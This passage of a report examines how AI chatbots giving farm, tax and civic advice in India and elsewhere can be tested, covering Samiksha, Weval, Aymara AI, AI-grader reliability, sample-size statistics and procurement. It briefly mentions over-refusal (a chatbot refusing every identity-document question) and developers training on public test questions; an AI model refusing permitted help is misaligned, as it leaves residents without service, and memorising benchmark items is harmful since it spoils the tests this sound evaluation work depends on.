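The allocation rule matters only if the two kinds of testing draw on the same resources. Developers and governments have advantages in testing for severe risks, including access to unreleased models and secret information about weapons, but others do this testing too. SecureBio helped test o3 on virology, and Ireri and colleagues name METR and Apollo Research as outside organisations that concentrate on catastrophic risks.

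Testing for high-profile risks and testing farming advice mostly require different experts. An agronomist in Bihar who checks pesticide advice would not otherwise be testing for bioweapons. The main cost of a small farming test is paying the agronomists, because running the model is cheap. Ireri and colleagues put the price of leading models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million output tokens. At $10, answers to 200 pesticide questions would cost about $2 if each took 1,000 tokens.

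Some of the work on severe risks can also make ordinary tests cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute has released Inspect, a free tool for building and running evaluations. Ireri and colleagues suggest using it to test models in several languages or with limited resources. A small team would still need to supply the local questions and correct answers, but it wouldn't have to write its own testing software.

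The two kinds of testing probably compete for engineers, for managers' attention and for time before a launch. Every test that can block a release may delay it, and a company under pressure from rivals will accept only so many delays. A grant-making foundation or a government institute with a fixed budget also has to choose between them. When OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, it announced no cuts to its severe-risk tests, but this doesn't show whether the extra work took staff from anything else.

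Developers could reduce the conflict by running some tests after release. Tests for bioweapons risks have to come before release because correcting the model afterwards wouldn't stop an epidemic. Many tests of crop advice or bookkeeping could run in the weeks after release, when the developer can still correct the model and most users haven't yet relied on a wrong answer. But some advice could poison someone the first time they followed it, so developers should still test the model before release with a short set of questions about the most dangerous pesticides.

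## What would extend testing to neglected domains, and what has been tried?

Local people and AI models can both write test questions easily, but marking the answers is harder because ordinary users often can't tell whether an answer is factually correct, and AI graders often disagree with people. Community testing has made substantial progress in India, where one project gathered almost 24,000 questions. That project measured the quality of answers but not whether the testing reduced harm.

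### One question about crop insurance

The Indian project, Samiksha, has three partners: Karya, which pays people on low incomes for digital work; Microsoft Research India; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to give the public more say over AI. It covers health, law, education and finance in 11 languages. Farming isn't a separate subject, but one finance question, written in Kannada, is about how insurance helps farmers when the rain fails or they lose a crop or an animal.

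Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, explain how a question like this leads to a score:

1. Researchers interviewed 14 civil-society organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. Insurance became one of the finance topics.
2. A native speaker wrote the question. Karya had told its workers to ask things they really wanted to know and to avoid anything that sounded like an exam.
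3. A language expert checked that the question was clear, on topic and free of personal details.
4. AI models answered it.
5. Native speakers rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 3 on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. AI graders used the same scale.

One answer to the insurance question described the general benefits of insurance but didn't name an Indian government scheme or explain who qualifies or how to claim. To illustrate the actual scoring rules with invented ratings, suppose a rater ticked one problem with the content (2 points), found no language problems (3), would trust the answer only after checking it (2), and saw partial local knowledge (2). The answer's score would be the average, 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25.

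People rated 14 models, and the average ratings ranged from about 2.43 for GPT-5 to 2.68 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Karya published the results in December 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

The individual failures are more useful than the averages. When someone asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment apps from Bangladesh. Another answer applied Bangladeshi labour law to an Indian worker. People speak Bengali in both countries, and the researchers hadn't told the models where the user lived. A farm chatbot with the same fault could recommend a pesticide that is legal only on the other side of the border, and a test in English would probably miss it.

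Samiksha's method has a serious weakness for farming. Raters in an earlier pilot struggled to judge whether answers were factually correct, so the full version asks whether they would trust the answer. A rater who doesn't know the right dose could give a top score to a fluent answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. Bhat and colleagues also held workshops with 11 experts, who rated only a small selection of answers. A farming version would need an agronomist to check the doses and farmers to judge whether they could understand the advice and afford to follow it.

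The questions themselves cost very little. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health questions that ran from June to August 2025. Fifteen workers wrote or adapted 1,590 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam at 10 rupees per question, or less than $200 in total. Each rating cost 20 rupees. At the same rates, the full project's 23,785 questions and 150,000 human ratings would cost about 3.2 million rupees, or around $35,000. This estimate excludes the cost of the researchers' time and of the coordinators, who trained the workers and gave feedback on their questions.

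The coordinators' work matters because people copy the examples they see. After reading a sample question about snake bites, several workers wrote questions about rat bites.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests for farming and law, with help from Digital Green and the legal non-profit Adalat AI. IT Brief India reports that Anthropic plans to publish the tests. Large developers usually leave crop advice to others, so this work is an exception, and it could bring agronomists' knowledge into the testing of a leading model.

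### Letting anyone write a test

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that neither AI companies nor academics can write a test for every setting, but local organisations know a lot about how AI fails in theirs. The project therefore built Weval, a website where anyone can write a test and try it on current models for free.

Test writers create a "blueprint", a file that lists the questions, models and marking criteria. An AI grader checks whether each answer meets the criteria, and test writers can also have the software search them for particular words. The site reruns public tests automatically, so test writers can see whether an update has made a model worse.

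Suppose an agronomist wrote a Weval test based on Wu's sesame, with four criteria: the answer must not recommend fomesafen, and it must ask about the growth stage, mention protective clothing and tell the farmer to read the label. With equal weights, an answer that recommended fomesafen but met the other three criteria would score 75%. Weval lets test writers give some criteria more weight, and if the fomesafen criterion counted seven times as much as each of the others, the score would fall to 30%. Failing any answer that recommends the herbicide would be safer still. A simple word search wouldn't be enough, because it would also penalise an answer that warned against fomesafen.

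Weval's early tests covered subjects such as mental-health safety and regional legal reasoning. The quality of these tests depends on who writes them. A developer could also train a model on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a charity choosing between models should keep some of its questions private.

Other Indian groups have built shared tests. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is an open collection of six benchmarks that includes questions about public digital services. A model should explain how to enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity system, but refuse to help someone cheat its identity checks. Testing both is a good approach for city services too, since a chatbot that refuses every question about identity documents is no use to residents.

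### Turning a rulebook into a test

AI can also write the questions from an official document. In an invented example, a herbicide label allows up to 1 litre per hectare on soybeans and requires people to stay out of the field for 24 hours. A model reads the label and writes several cases, such as a farmer who wants to use the product on sesame, or one who plans to weed the field the next morning. It also writes the expected answers. An agronomist corrects or deletes bad cases, the farm chatbot answers the rest, and another model compares its answers with the label.

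The government-question benchmarks described earlier used AI to write questions in much this way. Tax forms and permit rules suit the method well because they are public and fairly precise. When a rule changes, a city can generate new cases from the new text instead of paying someone to write them from scratch.

Aymara AI, the tool used in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, also automates the grading. A developer supplies a written safety policy, and the software generates questions, grades the answers as pass or fail, and explains each grade. The tool's own maker demonstrated it with 25 questions for each of ten policies. Most policies needed no hand-written examples, but three did, including those on hate speech and copyright.

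A test like this is limited by the source it is generated from. One of the ten policies requires the model to include a disclaimer with any medical, legal or financial advice and to avoid specific, high-stakes recommendations. A chatbot that gave the wrong tax deadline but advised the user to consult an accountant would arguably comply. A test generated from the tax authority's calendar would catch the mistake.

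Official documents also leave out much of what people ask about. A pesticide label doesn't include the nickname that market traders use for the product, and a town's permit rules may not mention the misunderstanding that brings most residents to the website. Farmers and front-desk staff should therefore add test cases of their own.

### Can an AI grader mark local answers?

AI graders can usually recognise a refusal, even in languages other than English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B-IT graded answers in five Indian languages, and a native speaker of each language checked 320 of its decisions. Agreement was almost perfect in four of the languages. The Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 decisions. In each case, the grader had marked an answer as a refusal but the speaker judged that the model had complied, an error that makes a model look safer than it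 is when the request is harmful.

Four of the 16 Telugu prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. A native speaker who checked a few answers to each prompt would probably have found the problem quickly.

Judging whether an answer is good is much harder. In the Samiksha pilot, scores from two AI graders, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's scores and about 0.40 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The graders gave nearly everything high marks and missed gaps and subtle errors that people noticed.

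In the full project, the AI graders ranked GPT-5 first overall. People who rated answers one at a time ranked it last, and the reviewers found its answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. But people who compared two answers side by side ranked it near the top, so the human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The gap between first and last place was only 0.25 points.

When Bhat and colleagues showed the grader Sarvam-M examples of human ratings, its ranking of the models moved much closer to people's, and GPT-5 dropped from first to sixth in that ranking. For farming or tax, giving the grader the correct answer would probably help more. Samiksha's graders saw only the question and the model's reply, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. A grader given the herbicide label has to compare two doses, which requires no knowledge of sesame. An expert should still grade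 a sample of the replies.

### A minimum set for one farm service

A charity with two programmers could run a short, fixed set of tests, but not a project like Samiksha. In December 2025 the Agency Fund, a charitable funder, helped bring together experts on testing AI in social services. One group tried to define a minimum set of safety tests, according to Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on misinformation and online abuse.

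Tattle's account doesn't list any tests, but it describes problems in real services. Some chatbots had revealed people's caste, and some users had asked about the sex of an unborn child, which Indian law forbids doctors to disclose. Tattle also recommends three design habits that the better chatbots had adopted partly to save money:

- limiting the length of conversations, because safeguards weaken as they go on
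- having a second model check each answer
- keeping a record of questions and answers, which many services still don't do

The limit on length needs care in farming. A chatbot that has only one turn can't ask which crop has yellow leaves.

The table gives a rough minimum test set for a farm-advice service. The categories come from failures described earlier, but the numbers are suggestions that nobody has tried.

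| Type of case | Cases | A safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which product to use on a particular crop | 25 | Names only products approved for that crop in that region |
| Dose and dilution | 25 | Stays within the limits on the label |
| Missing crop, symptom or growth stage | 20 | Asks for the missing detail |
| Local product names and dialect | 15 | Identifies the product correctly, or asks |
| Poisoning and protection | 10 | Sends a poisoned person for medical help and includes the label's precautions |
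| Harmful requests and private data | 5 | Declines |
| Random sample of real questions | 300 | Contains nothing likely to cause serious harm |

If an agronomist needed six minutes to mark each answer, all 400 would take 40 hours. Ireri and colleagues recommend tiered testing for teams with few resources. A farm service could run the 100 targeted cases after every change, and add the 300 real questions before launch and whenever it switches models. A single wrong product or dangerous dose should delay the launch until someone fixes the cause.

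### What 300 clean answers prove

If a service gives a seriously harmful answer to a share *p* of questions, the chance that 300 independent questions reveal no failures is

**(1 − p)^300**

When the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of passing all 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Higher failure rates make a clean result even less likely, so passing all 300 puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%.

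A rate just under 1% may still be too high for a widely used service. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean answers, which an agronomist would need 300 hours to mark at six minutes each.

The calculation also depends on how the testers chose and marked the questions:

- **Rewordings.** If the 300 questions are really 30 questions reworded ten times each, they may be worth little more than 30. A clean result would then put the limit at nearly 10%.
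- **Rare topics.** If 5% of farmers' questions concern pesticides, a random sample of 300 will include about 15. No failures among those 15 would show only that the failure rate on pesticide questions is below about 18%.
- **Missed errors.** If the person or model marking the answers catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 2%.

The 100 targeted cases help with the second problem, but the service can't add them to the 300 and claim a lower limit, because they are deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use.

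### Sampling from real questions

The best source of representative questions is what people have already asked. Random sampling will mostly turn up common, harmless questions, but testing only dangerous ones won't show how the service performs overall. Testers can solve this by sampling the two groups separately, then weighting the results by how often each kind of question occurs.

Suppose pesticide questions make up 5% of a chatbot's use. A tester marks the answers to 150 of them and finds six harmful (4%), then marks the answers to 150 other questions and finds three harmful (2%). The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.1%. Combining the two samples would give nine failures in 300, or 3%, which is too high because the tester deliberately made pesticide questions half the sample.

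Samiksha's pilot used real questions, which civil-society organisations supplied from their chatbots' records after getting users' consent and removing personal details. Workers adapted 260 of them into each of the three languages. Many of the questions made little sense on their own because they came from the middle of a conversation. For example, "How much should I use?" is no use as a test question without the earlier message about the crop. Hamna and colleagues plan to let workers expand such questions in future, even if this changes the original meaning. Keeping the whole conversation would be more realistic but would also keep more private information.

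Removing names may not protect people in a small place. A question about a rare disease in a village's only dairy herd identifies the farmer to the neighbours. As a compromise, the service could run the test itself, publish only the results, and let an outside expert inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

Getting access to users' questions is just as difficult. A charity can sample its own chatbot's records if it keeps any, but developers hold the questions that farmers ask ChatGPT or Doubao, and outsiders can't sample those unless the company agrees. Even a perfect sample would miss people who gave up on a chatbot because it didn't understand their language, so testers would have to find some of them and ask what they had wanted to know.

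### Asking before buying

Public buyers can make testing a condition of sale. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, publishes a fact sheet where vendors describe a system's training and test data, its performance and bias, and the conditions in which it works badly. A small town can use the form for free, without having to work out what to ask.

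Vendors supply the answers, which may be no more reliable than New York's own accuracy figures for MyCity. A buyer should ask for the test questions, the answers and the marking, as well as the final percentage. It could also write a few dozen questions about its own rules, keep them secret until the vendor's demonstration, and ask them again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

A town of 5,000 people has little power to insist on any of this, but 50 towns that buy the same chatbot could share the cost of one test and add their own local questions. National governments have more bargaining power, particularly when they buy a service for millions of farmers. Purchasing conditions don't help a farmer like Wu, who uses a general chatbot that no public body bought for him.

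### Which remedy should come first?

| Remedy | Main cost | Who has to act | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by local people | Coordinators and expert checks; questions cost about 10 rupees each | Community groups and a funder | Found answers that suited the wrong country |
| Tests generated from rules | Experts' time to check the cases | Anyone with a reliable source document | Measured errors about government rules |
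| Minimum test set | About a week of an agronomist's time | The organisation running the service | No trial of the set sketched here |
| Sampling from real use | Privacy work and marking | Whoever holds the records | Showed that single questions often lack context |
| Purchasing conditions | Staff time to check vendors' claims | Public buyers | Gave buyers a standard set of questions |

A small farm service should probably start with the minimum set, because it can do so without waiting for a developer, a funder or a new law. Generating the first drafts from pesticide labels would save time, and a few local farmers could then replace the stiff wording with their own. For the general chatbots that farmers and shop owners already use, only the developers can sample real questions and change the model.

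Samiksha, Weval and Aymara AI all measure answers, so their scores can't show whether testing prevents harm. A test protects people only if someone fixes the faults it finds. Digital Green's improvements to its farming model suggest that this can happen, though better answers on a test don't prove that fewer crops died.

A funder that supports several dozen farm chatbots could measure whether testing reduces harm to users. It could give a randomly chosen half of the chatbots' developers the test set and money to fix the problems it revealed, then give the other half the same help a year later. During that year, researchers would visit users of chatbots in both groups and record poisonings and ruined crops. If bad advice ruined the crops of one user in 100 and testing halved that rate, there would be about 50 losses among 10,000 users in the tested group and 100 among the same number in the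 other group.
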